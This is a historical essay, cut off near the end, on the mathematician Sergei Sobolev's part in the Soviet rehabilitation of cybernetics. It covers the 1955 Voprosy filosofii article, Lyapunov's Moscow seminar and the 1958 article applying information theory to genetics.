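# Sergei Sobolev's Role in the Rehabilitation of Soviet Cybernetics, 1955–1961

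## Why did cybernetics need defending, and who was Sobolev in 1955?

Cybernetics is the general study of control and communication in machines, living organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it and set out its programme in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. Soviet newspapers and journals condemned it as a "pseudoscience" in the early 1950s, yet by 1959 the Soviet Academy of Sciences had a council to coordinate work in it. Historians call this reversal the rehabilitation of cybernetics. Its public part began in 1955, when the philosophy journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Problems of Philosophy) printed "The Main Features of Cybernetics" by the mathematician Sergei Sobolev, the military computer specialist Anatoly Kitov and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. Sobolev was listed first, but it is hard to determine how much he contributed to the reversal, partly because so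 much of the evidence comes from participants and their families.

### What Wiener claimed

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, and a simple example is the governor James Watt fitted to the steam engine. The engine turns an upright shaft from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve. The engine slows, the balls sink, and the valve opens again. The engine's speed thus controls its steam supply, and because each change in supply counteracts the change in speed, engineers call this negative feedback.

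Soviet engineers had studied such regulators for years and found little to surprise them in a foreign "science of control", as the philosopher Krushanov (2021) points out in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR"). Wiener's ideas were new in their scope. He and his followers held that negative feedback also steadies the living body and society, and they compared the brain with the electronic computer. The historian Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, lists the parallels they drew between thinking and computation, between human memory and computer storage, and between the neuron, which either fires or does not, and a circuit element that is either on or off.

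Wiener's claim about society was looser. He thought any organism holds together by acquiring, keeping and passing on information, and that a society does this partly through the press, the post, schools and the church. But he warned against expecting too much of the social sciences.

Even the modest version contradicted official Soviet Marxist philosophy, which taught that the "higher forms" of matter could not be reduced to the lower ones, so that life and society each had laws of their own. Anyone who put a steam governor, a nervous system and a national economy under one theory contradicted this doctrine, even if he didn't care about philosophy. The computer scientist Dmitri Pospelov, who attended some of the early debates, gives the doctrine as the reason Wiener's book went into closed library collections, in his introduction to *Очерки истории информатики в России* ("Essays on the History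 of Informatics in Russia"; Pospelov and Fet, 1998).

### The attacks of 1950–1954

The campaign against cybernetics started with the January 1950 cover of *Time*, which showed the Harvard Mark III, an early computer, under the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" Soviet journalists were looking for material to fill their anti-American propaganda quota, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). In May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta*, published an article mocking the American excitement over "thinking machines". *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) quotes the article's description of Wiener as old, fleshy and fond of cigars. Research libraries then took Wiener's *Cybernetics* out of regular circulation, and apparently only secret military libraries kept it. A 1951 volume grouped Wiener with the philosophers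 Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap as "semantic obscurantists". In 1952 *Literaturnaya gazeta* attacked cybernetics by name, and other periodicals followed. Only about ten such publications appeared in all, two of them more influential than the rest.

One attack on cybernetics appeared in *Voprosy filosofii*, whose contents readers took as the official view. *Кому служит кибернетика* ("Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?"), published under the pseudonym "Materialist" (1953), made three main charges.

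The first was mechanism, the error of explaining life and society as if they were machinery. Materialist quoted a London professor, John Young, who described the brain as a giant computer with 15 billion cells, where the largest existing machine had 23,000 valves. Materialist replied that Young had ignored a difference in kind, which mattered more than the numbers. Grey Walter had built a device that moved at a whistle, approached weak light, retreated from strong light and went round obstacles, and Wiener saw nothing to prevent a machine from showing conditioned reflexes. Materialist argued that Walter's device had nothing in common with human reflexes, and that the physiologist Ivan Pavlov had already given the true, materialist account of the brain, including the special part that speech plays in human beings.

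The second charge, idealism, seems at odds with the first, mechanism, since an idealist puts mind before matter and a mechanist does nearly the opposite. Materialist joined the two by calling cybernetics "mechanism turning into idealism", a sterile flower on the tree of knowledge that had grown from exaggerating one feature of knowledge. A Soviet philosopher would have recognised this as close to Lenin's own description of idealism, but it is a weak argument. Gerovitch reports a more specific version from the wider campaign, in which critics objected that cyberneticians treated information as non-material and replaced reality with formulae.

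The last charge was that cybernetics served imperialism, and Materialist had some real evidence for it. American computer laboratories did work for the navy, the army and the makers of guided missiles, as the American author Edmund Berkeley had openly reported. Materialist also accused cyberneticians of wanting factories without workers, and so without strikes or uprisings. As proof, Materialist cited Wiener's prediction that, after the new industrial revolution, a person of average ability would have nothing to sell that was worth paying for. Materialist presented this as a programme, although Wiener had meant it as a warning.

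The other important text was the entry "Cybernetics" in the fourth edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, which Pospelov and Fet reprint in full. The publisher cleared the dictionary for printing on 26 January 1954, with a run of 1.5 million copies. The entry's anonymous author called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience" and a form of modern mechanism that equated the brain with a calculating machine and social life with a system of electrical and radio communications. The author described cybernetics as hostile to dialectical materialism, to Pavlov and to the Marxist account of social laws, but fully compatible with idealism. The entry ended by calling cybernetics both an ideological weapon of imperialist reaction and a means of carrying out aggressive military plans.

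Such abuse was routine for the time. Peters finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part, and thinks the motive was overwhelmingly anti-American and had little to do with cybernetics itself. Genetics had fared far worse. In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko denounced Soviet geneticists as enemies of Soviet ideology in a speech that Stalin had edited. Still, the campaign against cybernetics had not quite ended when Sobolev and his co-authors published their paper. The first 1955 issue of Moscow University's bulletin carried another article calling cybernetics a pseudoscience.

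### Why computers escaped

Materialist admired computers. The same article praises them for doing arithmetic in thousandths of a second, finishing in minutes what took skilled mathematicians a week, and making no mistakes. Materialist wrote that Soviet institutions were already using them successfully and that they could help to design factories, tall buildings and bridges. Even using them for economic and statistical calculations was acceptable. Materialist objected when somebody treated the machine as a model of something else.

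Critics had a practical reason for drawing the line there, since condemning the machines themselves would have meant condemning state policy. In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, a secret government decree had launched two projects to build large electronic computers. Nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defence all needed more calculation than people could do by hand.

Computer specialists adopted a strategy that Gerovitch calls "de-ideologization": they kept the neutral technical content of a Western theory and left its philosophy to the critics. In a secret 1952 report, Sergei Lebedev, who had built the first Soviet stored-program computer, and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh dismissed comparisons between a computer and the human brain as "totally absurd" and asked for urgent measures to catch up with the Americans. The editor of a translated American handbook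 announced that he had cut its analogies between people and machines. Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" came out in Russian as "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". Authors wrote "storage" for "memory" and "data" for "information". One scientist explained in 1954 that these substitutes prevented Wiener's analogies without changing the meaning.

Computer specialists had kept the machines safe by publicly describing them only as very fast calculators. Their possible uses in biology or the study of society were not discussed, and few people were in a position to complain because the military took nearly all the machine time. A defender of cybernetics in 1955 therefore had to argue in print for the wider uses that the specialists had given up claiming.

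### Did philosophers persecute the field?

Krushanov, who works at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, thinks that Soviet philosophers have been judged unfairly. He argues that nobody could have ordered a national campaign against cybernetics during the struggle for power that followed Stalin's death in March 1953. He thinks the Materialist article was probably the idea of one man, Fyodor Konstantinov, who had taken over *Voprosy filosofii* in 1952 and needed a conspicuous ideological gesture. The author of the dictionary entry may not have been a philosopher. Krushanov repeats a story from a 2016 book by Vasily Pikhorovich that E. A. Shkabara, Lebedev's deputy in building the first computer, wrote it. He adds in an undated note, *Кибернетика и ее осмысление в СССР* ("Cybernetics and Its Interpretation in the USSR"), that the entry led to no repression of cyberneticians.

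The last point has the strongest support. Materialist attacks Wiener, Berkeley, Young, Walter and an American admiral, but names no Soviet scientist as a cybernetician. Lysenko's targets in 1948 had laboratories and posts to lose, whereas in 1953 hardly anyone in the Soviet Union called himself a cybernetician and could be dismissed for it.

The rest is weaker. Stalin's death cannot explain articles that appeared in 1950, 1951 and 1952. Konstantinov edited the country's leading philosophy journal, so if he commissioned the 1953 article, that hardly clears the philosophers. The Shkabara story comes from a source whom Pikhorovich neither names nor vouches for. It isn't absurd, since The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* names Shkabara among the computer builders who published denunciations of Wiener while praising their own work. But that is far from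 showing that she wrote this entry, and two philosophers, Mark Rozental and Pavel Yudin, edited the dictionary and put their names to it.

The journalist Agapov and psychologists joined philosophers in attacking cybernetics. Together they made the subject unmentionable, which did damage without any arrests. The Russian translation of Wiener's book appeared ten years after the original. The case of the logician Sofya Yanovskaya was also a warning. In 1950 *Voprosy filosofii* accused her of being too conciliatory towards idealism in the Western textbooks she edited, and she had to justify herself in its pages. In Pospelov and Fet, Pospelov concludes that after 1953 no patriotic scientist could openly work on anything so odious. He was on the winning side and tells the story that way, but specialists did carefully avoid the word "memory", which supports his claim.

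### Sobolev's position

Sobolev, born in 1908, had become known in the 1930s for his work on partial differential equations, which describe phenomena such as waves, heat and fluid flow. He extended the definition of a derivative so that functions too rough to have an ordinary derivative could still count as solutions. The spaces of functions defined in this way are called Sobolev spaces.

By the early 1950s Sobolev was a full member of the Academy of Sciences, or "academician", the highest rank in Soviet science. He was also second in command at the Institute of Atomic Energy, where, according to Gerovitch, he ran the calculations needed to design nuclear weapons. In 1952 he took the chair of computational mathematics at Moscow University, which he held until 1959. Lyapunov taught the department's students a course on the principles of programming in 1952–53, so he and Sobolev, two of the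 1955 article's three authors, already had a working connection.

Sobolev's weapons post made him a patron of computing, because his calculations kept outgrowing the available machines. Gerovitch describes him renting computer time, finding scarce parts and commissioning new computers. The best-documented case is the M-1, which nine designers and technicians under Isaak Bruk built at the Energy Institute in Moscow and started up in early 1952. One of them said they built it "semi-legally". Sobolev, who could requisition almost anything for the bomb, helped them get vacuum tubes, which were extremely scarce, and atomic researchers became the machine's first users. Gerovitch takes this episode from Boris Malinovskii's 1995 history of Soviet computing and cites no archival document for it. Under Sobolev's patronage, the atomic institute also built a small digital computer, which was running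 by November 1953.

Gerovitch also credits him with sponsoring an original computer at Moscow University's computation centre, a ternary machine that used three digits instead of the usual two. The university founded the centre only in 1955, so the machine came later and could have added little to his standing when the article came out.

Before 1955, Sobolev is known to have supported computers only as calculators, a use that critics of cybernetics also approved. None of that support shows him defending Wiener. Whatever his private views, his record gave no grounds for ideological suspicion at the time of the 1955 article.

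Sobolev's name helped his two less eminent co-authors, partly because any reader could see his rank. When a Czech journal translated the article the next year, as Sobolev, Kitov and Ljapunov (1956), *Základní rysy kybernetiky*, the by-line gave the title "Akademik" only to Sobolev. His weapons work was secret, but the officials who decided what could be published could have known about it. It would have been awkward to accuse the man responsible for the bomb's mathematics of grovelling before the West.

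Physicists had set a precedent in 1949, when, Gerovitch relates, those at the Academy reportedly stopped an ideological purge of their subject by pointing out that the atomic bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics. Their opponents at Moscow University had plenty of quotations from the Marxist classics but could not claim credit for the bomb. Sobolev could speak with the same kind of authority as the Academy physicists.

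The parallel with the physicists is limited, though. They could say that the weapon required the condemned theories themselves, whereas Sobolev could say that computers were necessary, which Materialist had already granted. His rank might protect the authors and win them a hearing, but it was no evidence that a brain, a factory and an anti-aircraft gun obey common laws of control.

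## What did Sobolev do for the 1955 article and the lectures around it?

Sobolev's name came first on the article, but according to Modest Haase-Rapoport, who gave the fullest recollection of how it began, Kitov wrote it and Sobolev agreed to sign. Haase-Rapoport was a military engineer who was trying to get cybernetics a hearing at the same time. He told the story twice, and Pospelov and Fet print both versions.

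### Kitov's draft

Haase-Rapoport gave the first version in December 1983, when he opened a Moscow seminar on the history of cybernetics. A research institute of the army's Main Artillery Directorate ran a seminar on the philosophy of science, and around mid-1954 its members decided to hear what was worthwhile in cybernetics. They asked Haase-Rapoport, the engineer Igor Poletaev and Kitov to speak. Haase-Rapoport talked rather drily about automatic regulation. Poletaev, who had read Isaak Bruk's copy of Wiener, won applause, which had never happened at that seminar before. Kitov brought a fairly long article on cybernetics. Lyapunov then added several pages and showed it to Sobolev, who agreed to sign it too.

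His memory wasn't perfect. A few sentences earlier he had told the same audience that Kitov couldn't come to that session. In a 1989 article he moved the session to the second half of 1954 and implied that all three men spoke. There he wrote only that Lyapunov and Sobolev read Kitov's text and that it became the basis of the published article. He didn't mention added pages or a signature. In both versions, though, Kitov had written a text before Sobolev saw it.

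### Which came first, the lectures or the article?

Pospelov tells a different story in his introduction to Pospelov and Fet. Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev took a reply to Materialist to *Voprosy filosofii*, and the editors, surprisingly, didn't argue and asked only for permission from the Central Committee, the leading body of the Communist Party. Its science department read the text, consulted a few people and told the three men that their initiative was timely, but advised them to win support among scientists first. Pospelov explains that senior officials never acted in their own name and liked to have the backing of specialists. Kitov and Lyapunov therefore organised a series of talks. The text reached the journal's editors early in 1955, after about a year and a half of these talks.

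In the rival version, Kitov had been lecturing on cybernetics since 1953 and later persuaded the two mathematicians to join him as authors. The article would then have come from his lectures, and no official would have had to suggest the lectures.

Pospelov's order of events fits the dates badly. A year and a half before early 1955 is mid-1953, and Materialist's attack appeared only in the fifth of that year's bimonthly issues, so nobody could yet have been campaigning for an article that answered it. If Haase-Rapoport is right about the draft, it dates from mid-1954 at the earliest, after some of the talks had taken place. The authors also wrote in their opening footnote that they had taken account of the discussions after their talks. Probably some talks came first, then the draft, then the approach to the Central Committee and more talks. The science department may well have given the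 advice Pospelov describes, although he cites no party document for it.

### Did Sobolev lecture?

The best-remembered talk took place at the Moscow Mathematical Society in the spring of 1954. The mathematician Vladimir Korolyuk, then a postgraduate student of Andrei Kolmogorov, was in the packed hall. According to Korolyuk in *Rehabilitation of Cybernetics*, Kitov spoke first, and his uniform helped: "Who dare argue or contradict the man in military uniform". Lyapunov then discussed the links between computers, mathematical logic and the theory of algorithms, and the mathematician Mikhail Shura-Bura finished with the problems of programming.

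Korolyuk wrote this in 2008, in a tribute to Kitov. He surely overstates the effect of Kitov's talk when he says that cybernetics had won by the end of it, since attacks in print continued into 1955. More importantly, he doesn't mention Sobolev, which suggests that Sobolev did not defend cybernetics there. A postgraduate might forget one of several speakers after half a century, but an academician defending a forbidden subject before an audience of mathematicians would have been hard to forget.

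The talks that can be traced, nearly all of them through Pospelov and Fet, are these:

| Date | Place | Recorded speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 1953 | Moscow Mathematical Society | Kolmogorov, on information |
| Spring 1954 | Moscow Mathematical Society | Kitov, Lyapunov, Shura-Bura |
| 24 June 1954 | Energy Institute | Lyapunov |
| 1954 | Moscow University, seminar on machine mathematics | Lyapunov |
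| Mid or late 1954 | Artillery research institute | Haase-Rapoport, Poletaev, perhaps Kitov |
| Undated | Moscow University, biology faculty | "the authors" |
| Undated | Steklov Mathematical Institute | "the authors" |
| Undated | Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Engineering | "the authors" |

The last three talks come from the article's footnote, which also lists the Energy Institute and the seminar on machine mathematics. The footnote credits all five talks to "the authors" without naming the speaker at each. Sobolev could have given one of the last three, but no memoir mentions him doing so. Lyapunov himself worked at the Steklov Institute, and Pospelov credits the whole series to Lyapunov and Kitov.

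The stenographic record of Lyapunov's talk at the Energy Institute shows the resistance the speakers faced. He argued that a machine running the lifts in a tall building, or a hypothetical one proving theorems in plane geometry, might look intelligent, but that the creative work was done by the person who wrote the program. When his listeners pressed him, he cited the Michelson experiment, which had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. A machine might work out that the result contradicted classical physics, he said, but he couldn't imagine it creating a new theory. He also conceded that he had spent too long explaining why cybernetics shouldn't be dismissed and too little on what it contained. At the university seminar, Pospelov saw philosophers and biologists argue with Lyapunov so fiercely that the meeting needed two long breaks, during which people settled some of the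 objections in private.

### What the article claimed

The 1955 article defined cybernetics as a body of theories, hypotheses and points of view about control and communication in automatic machines and living organisms. The definition did not mention society. The article divided the subject into information theory, the theory of computers and the theory of automatic control.

Information, as they defined it, is news of an outcome that nobody knew beforehand. Its amount has nothing to do with the energy that carries it, since one telephone call can stop a factory and another can wish somebody a happy holiday. They took their measure from Claude Shannon. If a source can send n equally likely messages, each carries log₂ n units, so one message out of eight carries three. When the probabilities P₁, …, Pₙ differ, the average amount is

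H = −(P₁ log₂ P₁ + … + Pₙ log₂ Pₙ).

A fair coin yields one unit of information per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields only about 0.47, because the result is rarely surprising. The authors hoped that this quantity would let scientists treat very different processes together, as the concept of energy had done. They described control as using small, information-carrying amounts of energy to direct large ones.

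They then compared the computer with the brain, which specialists had carefully avoided doing in print. A computer stores its program with its numbers, so it can alter its own instructions, and it can choose its next step based on the results so far. The authors called this a "self-organising" process and likened it to how the brain solves a logical problem. They also adopted Wiener's comparison of the neuron with an on-off circuit element, adding that a neuron fires only when enough of its neighbours fire within a short interval. They admitted that this was a simplification, since the arrangement of the connections matters and some connections prevent firing.

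Materialist had used Pavlov to argue against such comparisons, but the authors used him to support theirs. They wrote that one could program a machine to give a particular answer to a signal, more reliably the more often the signal came, and to forget the answer if the signal stopped. They argued that physiologists, who had so far only been able to watch the brain at work, could now extend Pavlov's objective method by experimenting on models of it.

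Much of the article, however, explains why a machine is not a brain. A brain keeps working when individual cells die, whereas one bad contact can stop a computer. The brain's local wiring is partly random, and the brain develops without limit. The authors promised that machines would never replace it, any more than an excavator replaces hands.

They were bolder on Wiener, quoting his remark that "information is information, not matter or energy" and his warning that no materialism which denied this could survive. This was close to what critics had condemned as idealism. They explained that Wiener meant only that a machine's "thinking" depends on the program people put into it, a convenient reading that his sentence hardly supports. They were more accurate in pointing out that he had criticised capitalism and doubted that mathematics could find the laws of history.

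The article ends with a political argument that some Soviet philosophers had made a serious mistake by rejecting cybernetics because of the sensation around it abroad. The authors even suggested that reactionaries might have spread the idealist interpretation to mislead Soviet scientists and slow their work. They offered no evidence, but the suggestion was clever because it implied that a philosopher who kept up the attack was helping the enemy. They also stressed practical uses such as machine translation, railway scheduling and aiming an aircraft's guns at a moving target, and more than once mentioned the military value of automatic machines.

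### The editors' meeting of May 1955

Pospelov and Fet print a transcript, dated 26 May 1955, of the meeting at which the editors of *Voprosy filosofii* went through the proofs. The transcript comes from the archive of Lyapunov's daughter. Mark Rozental, the deputy editor, ran the meeting, although he had co-edited the dictionary that condemned cybernetics.

Semenov, a member of the journal's staff, began by saying that the article had already come before the board once. He said the journal needed scientists to correct the "inaccuracies" the editors had allowed in treating cybernetics as a pseudoscience. Both he and the philosopher and mathematician Arnošt Kolman called the text "Sobolev's article". Kolman's own article, "What Is Cybernetics?", was to supply the philosophy. He was an odd ally, because in the 1930s he had made political accusations against several leading scientists, including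 Nikolai Luzin, Lyapunov's teacher. But he knew the foreign literature and wrote in the style the journal's readers expected. Pospelov thinks Kolman's article won over people whose job was to pass ideological judgement.

Kitov and Lyapunov defended "Sobolev's article". Mikhail Kammari, the editor-in-chief, complained that the authors came too close to equating machine and human functions when they wrote that a machine has "memory". Kitov asked why they had to say "storage device" instead. He said that memory was the ability to keep information, and that people should look for the real difference between man and machine, which was that man was a social being. Lyapunov added that every student already used the word "memory".

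The argument over creativity was harder. The philosopher Pavel Kopnin wanted the article to stress that a machine cannot set itself goals or judge whether its thoughts match reality. Kitov said that a machine could produce a result no human being had reached. Lyapunov had been thinking about this since his talk the previous June and had changed his view. He now said that a machine given Euclid's axioms could arrive at non-Euclidean geometry by varying them and checking which variations led to absurdity. Sidorov, the journal's executive secretary, and Rozental both asked whether he meant after a human being had discovered it. Lyapunov replied that a machine could search through more variants than a person could. He thought it safer not to predict that creative acts were impossible for machines, because if philosophers did so and an engineer then built a machine that performed them, people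 would say that Soviet ideology was worthless.

The meeting also discussed how the article should treat Wiener. Kolman warned that Wiener's second book contained criticism of the Soviet Union and advised the authors not to overpraise him. He also claimed, wrongly, that Wiener's books were banned in the West. Kitov immediately argued that if Wiener was in trouble there, the journal should support him. Rozental first suggested trimming the praise, but he closed the discussion by telling the authors to keep Wiener in the article.

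Sidorov read several passages aloud from the proofs, so one can see what changed in print:

- The proofs put the "fundamental, qualitative difference" between human thought and a machine down to the huge difference in the number of their elements. Rozental objected that philosophers meant something else by a qualitative difference, namely labour and social life. The printed sentence gives no cause, and the number of nerve cells comes up separately.
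- The proofs said that machines could model only narrow processes of thought "at the present stage" of their development. Sidorov feared that this left room for machines to replace man later, and the phrase disappeared.
- The proofs called it "experimentally" established that feedback in living organisms allows an "exact" mathematical description. Both words went.

The printed text kept the word "memory." It is more cautious about creativity than Lyapunov had been at the meeting, and calls human creativity "practically unattainable in full measure" for a machine. These losses were modest, and the editors kept the comparison of brain and computer. When the publisher printed more copies of the dictionary in 1955, it left out the entry on cybernetics.

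The transcript of the meeting at which Rozental accepted the article contains no remarks by Sobolev. It has no attendance list, so he may have been there without speaking, and he may have spoken at the earlier meeting. He comes up only once, when Kolman mentioned that "Comrade Sobolev" had read and commented on Kolman's companion article, but Kolman didn't say what the comments were.

### Who wrote it?

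The order of names in the by-line doesn't show how much Sobolev contributed. He is listed first, although his name comes after Kitov's and Lyapunov's in the Russian alphabet, so somebody moved the academician to the front and left the other two in alphabetical order. That would also explain the phrase "Sobolev's article", since a busy editor refers to a text by the first name listed.

The case for Kitov as the writer rests mainly on Haase-Rapoport, who was recalling events from about thirty years earlier. He had worked in the same military circle as Kitov, but he doesn't seem to have been promoting him, since his 1989 article names Lyapunov as the man who started cybernetic research in the country. Other witnesses have clearer loyalties. Lyapunov's colleagues, in the memoirs that Pospelov and Fet collected, say he published the article "jointly with" Sobolev and Kitov. Kitov's son Vladimir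 co-edited a memorial volume, Shilov and Kitov (2021), *Анатолий Иванович Китов* ("Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov"), partly to reclaim projects that had been credited to other people. Neither camp presents Sobolev as the writer.

The transcript supports Haase-Rapoport better than any memoir. Kitov and Lyapunov defended the wording as their own. Lyapunov asked for the stenographer's record so that "we" could put the text in order, which probably explains how his family came to have it. He also said that he and Kitov were trying to get Wiener's book published in Russian, and did not name Sobolev as part of that effort.

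The article's text gives little evidence of what Sobolev contributed. It lists functional analysis, his own field, among the mathematical tools of cybernetics but never uses it. It also wrongly states that Shannon's formula is the only one that varies continuously with the probabilities, equals zero only when the outcome is certain and is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. The formula 1 − (P₁² + … + Pₙ²) has all three properties too. Sobolev would have noticed the mistake if he had checked, but so would Lyapunov, so it can't show which of them read the proofs carelessly.

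It seems safe to call Kitov the main author and Lyapunov the second. Sobolev probably did more than lend his name. He had commented on Kolman's article, so he likely read the one he was signing. He may have changed things in it, but nobody has identified a sentence as his. He also accepted a share of the risk. The mathematician Abram Fet, who knew Lyapunov later, thought that defending cybernetics in 1955 took considerable courage, since nobody could tell which way the authorities would turn. If the Central Committee's science department had already called the initiative timely, the danger was smaller than Fet supposed, and smaller for Sobolev than for the other two.

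## Where does Sobolev appear in the seminars, meetings and papers of 1955–1958?

After the 1955 article, cybernetics became a subject that people studied mostly through a seminar that Lyapunov ran at Moscow University. Sobolev supported the seminar but isn't among its listed speakers. In 1958 he and Lyapunov published another article, with Sobolev listed first, in which they used cybernetics to defend classical genetics.

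### Lyapunov's seminar

Pospelov and Fet reprint Haase-Rapoport's history of the seminar, which includes a list of its talks. The seminar usually met twice a month at six in the evening in the university's main building. Haase-Rapoport remembered it meeting on Fridays, although the dates he lists for 1955–56 are all Mondays. The speaker talked for an hour at most, and questions and argument took up the rest of the evening. The discussion could involve more than ten people and continue into the next session.

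Lyapunov had started the seminar for students and postgraduates, but mathematics professors attended from the first year. Biologists, engineers, philosophers, journalists and makers of popular-science films joined them. Talks by biologists alternated with talks by mathematicians and engineers so that the participants would learn to understand one another. In the spring of 1957 the talks covered the control of speech, disorders of vision, switching circuits and economic planning.

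Pospelov cites this history for a total of 141 sessions, but Haase-Rapoport's text and list both give 121, so 141 is probably a slip. The seminar had met 64 times by the summer of 1958 and continued until 1964.

The seminar also did work that no official body was yet doing. Members discussed the manuscript of *Signal*, Igor Poletaev's 1958 book on cybernetics. They recommended foreign books for translation and usually found translators among themselves. One result was the Russian edition of *Automata Studies*, edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, which came out in 1956, the same year as the original. The seminar and its bureau, which met in Lyapunov's flat, also went over the plans for the first cybernetics institutes, in Ukraine and Georgia. Haase-Rapoport says that until 1960 the seminar in effect coordinated cybernetic research for the whole country.

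### The session of 14 November 1955

An unknown note-taker recorded one early session, and the mathematician Vladimir Uspensky kept a typed copy of the notes. Lyapunov asked how far one could describe elementary thinking as an algorithm, a fixed procedure that a machine could follow.

He began with the unconditioned reflex, an inborn response, and the conditioned reflex, which an animal acquires when a new stimulus repeatedly accompanies an old one. Dogs, but not hens, also seemed capable of what he called elementary extrapolation. A dog that has learned to respond to the stimuli C₁, …, Cₙ may then meet Cₙ₊₁, which is similar but new. If the dog responds correctly, it has done something like estimating a function at a new point from its values at n known points. Lyapunov wanted to know whether this was a separate ability or only a set of conditioned reflexes.

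Leonid Krushinsky, a specialist in animal behaviour, reported experiments in which he fed a dog behind a screen. A man then hid the bowl in a box, out of the dog's sight, and carried away both the box and a flat sheet of plywood painted the same colour. The dog had to decide which to follow. It chose correctly in 23 trials, chose wrongly in 9 and made no choice in 4. The dogs behaved as if they understood that a flat sheet cannot hide a bowl. Krushinsky said that special boxes had ruled out smell as a cue.

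Lyapunov thought puppies would settle the matter, since a puppy that had never chased food should fail if extrapolation was only accumulated reflexes. Krushinsky's puppies chose correctly 16 times, chose wrongly 6 times, and made no choice in 14 trials. But they were four or five months old and had already had plenty of time to learn about food, so the result does little to settle the question. Uspensky suggested that a dog might not distinguish a bowl from a box. Krushinsky replied that dogs had also followed a box wrapped to look like nothing they knew.

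The discussion then turned to heredity. Lyapunov asked whether single genes controlled some inborn reflexes. Crossing animals that reacted differently could test this by showing whether their descendants separated into distinct types, as Gregor Mendel's peas had. He also wondered whether an animal's inborn "programs" lay in the large-scale structure of its nervous system or in controlling molecules of the kind the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had proposed. Krushinsky doubted the molecular explanation, at least for nerve cells. He also called the seminar rather muddled and said its members needed a common language and shouldn't keep looking back to Pavlov.

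Lysenko's school rejected Mendelian genetics, so these questions were politically charged in 1955. Sobolev is not among the ten people who speak in the record.

### What did Sobolev's support amount to?

Haase-Rapoport writes that Lyapunov organised the seminar with Sobolev's support, but doesn't explain what the support was. The first issue of *Problems of Cybernetics*, the series Lyapunov founded, listed the sessions of 1956–57 as those of a seminar attached to the department of computational mathematics, which Sobolev headed. He probably gave the seminar an official place in the university, which it would have needed because so many participants were outsiders.

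This was useful but perhaps less daring than it sounds. None of the twelve talks listed for 1954–55 has "cybernetics" in its title, and most are about computers and programming, his department's usual work. The exceptions include talks on Shannon's mechanical mouse and on a program that imitated conditioned reflexes. The word first appears in a talk title on 10 October 1955, when Lyapunov spoke, months after the editors of *Voprosy filosofii* had accepted the article.

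Sobolev may have attended without speaking, since Haase-Rapoport lists all the speakers but only some of the other participants. But Lyapunov gave 17 talks there and Sobolev gave none.

### The congress, the Academy session and the books

The accounts in Pospelov and Fet don't describe Sobolev taking part in the larger events of these years either. In the summer of 1956 the Third All-Union Mathematical Congress had a cybernetics section, with talks on programming and cybernetic theory. That October the Academy of Sciences held a session on automating production and took a favourable view of what cybernetics could contribute. Keldysh, who had dismissed comparisons between computers and brains in 1952, gave a joint report there with Lyapunov and Shura-Bura. Kolmogorov lectured on information theory to a packed hall.

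According to Haase-Rapoport, Lyapunov and other members of the seminar had the idea of publishing Wiener's *Cybernetics* in Russian, and Aksel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer, backed them. I. V. Solovyov translated the book and Gely Povarov edited it. The 1958 edition left out every passage that a reader might take as criticism of the Soviet system.

*Problems of Cybernetics* began the same year and ran to 41 volumes. The first issue set out the ideas of the October 1956 report, and its preface described cybernetics as a science that is mathematical in its methods. Kolmogorov had already taken a different view in his January 1957 notes for an encyclopaedia article. He didn't want to exclude subjects that so far only biologists, physiologists or psychologists could describe.

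Uspensky, a participant, recalled that Sobolev attended the conference on mathematical linguistics in Leningrad in April 1959, slightly after this period, along with the mathematicians Leonid Kantorovich and Andrei Markov. Uspensky adds that Kantorovich and Markov spoke in the discussions, which suggests that Sobolev did not.

### "Cybernetics and Natural Science"

Sobolev's main contribution to cybernetics in these years was therefore in print, in an article with Lyapunov. A Czech journal published a translation, *Kybernetika a přírodověda* (1959), under the names Sobolew and Ljapunov. A footnote gives the original as *Voprosy filosofii*, 1958, no. 5. The translation doesn't mention an earlier lecture, though the national conference on the philosophical problems of natural science, held by the Academy and the Ministry of Higher Education in 1958, would have been an obvious occasion for one.

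The article opens with four definitions of cybernetics then in use: the mathematical study of control systems; the science of control in machines, organisms and society; the science of sending, processing and storing information; and the study of the algorithms that describe control. The authors admitted that this looked like confusion. They thought that this, along with sensational popular writing, might explain the hostile reception of cybernetics in the Soviet press, an explanation that was generous to the critics. They then described what people in the field did, without choosing a definition.

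In their account, a controller sends orders to a working part and uses feedback from it to decide what to do next. To process the feedback, it needs an algorithm. Their example was raising a number a to the power 128. Squaring it gives a², squaring the result gives a⁴, and seven squarings give a¹²⁸. The procedure must also count the squarings and stop after the seventh. A factory's control program would contain far more steps and conditions but have the same basic structure.

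The authors also said more about coding than the 1955 article had. A sender can save time by giving likely messages short signals and rare ones long signals. Suppose four messages have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Signals of equal length would need two binary digits each. With the signals 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average length is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 digits.

This equals Shannon's measure of information for these probabilities, so no code for single messages can have a shorter average length. But speed conflicts with reliability. People can usually correct a few wrong letters in a telegram because most strings of letters mean nothing and the meaningful ones differ from each other in several letters. A code that removes all this redundancy makes errors much harder to notice.

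### Heredity as information

The boldest part of the article applies these ideas to genetics. Sobolev and Lyapunov wrote that parents pass on information in discrete form, coded in the structure of nucleic acid molecules, which the chromosomes distribute in exact amounts. As the organism grows, every new cell receives copies of these molecules, and their structure determines which proteins the cell makes. A difference between molecules can thus grow into a visible difference between animals, which they called the "amplifier principle". They compared the information in one such molecule to that in a thick book.

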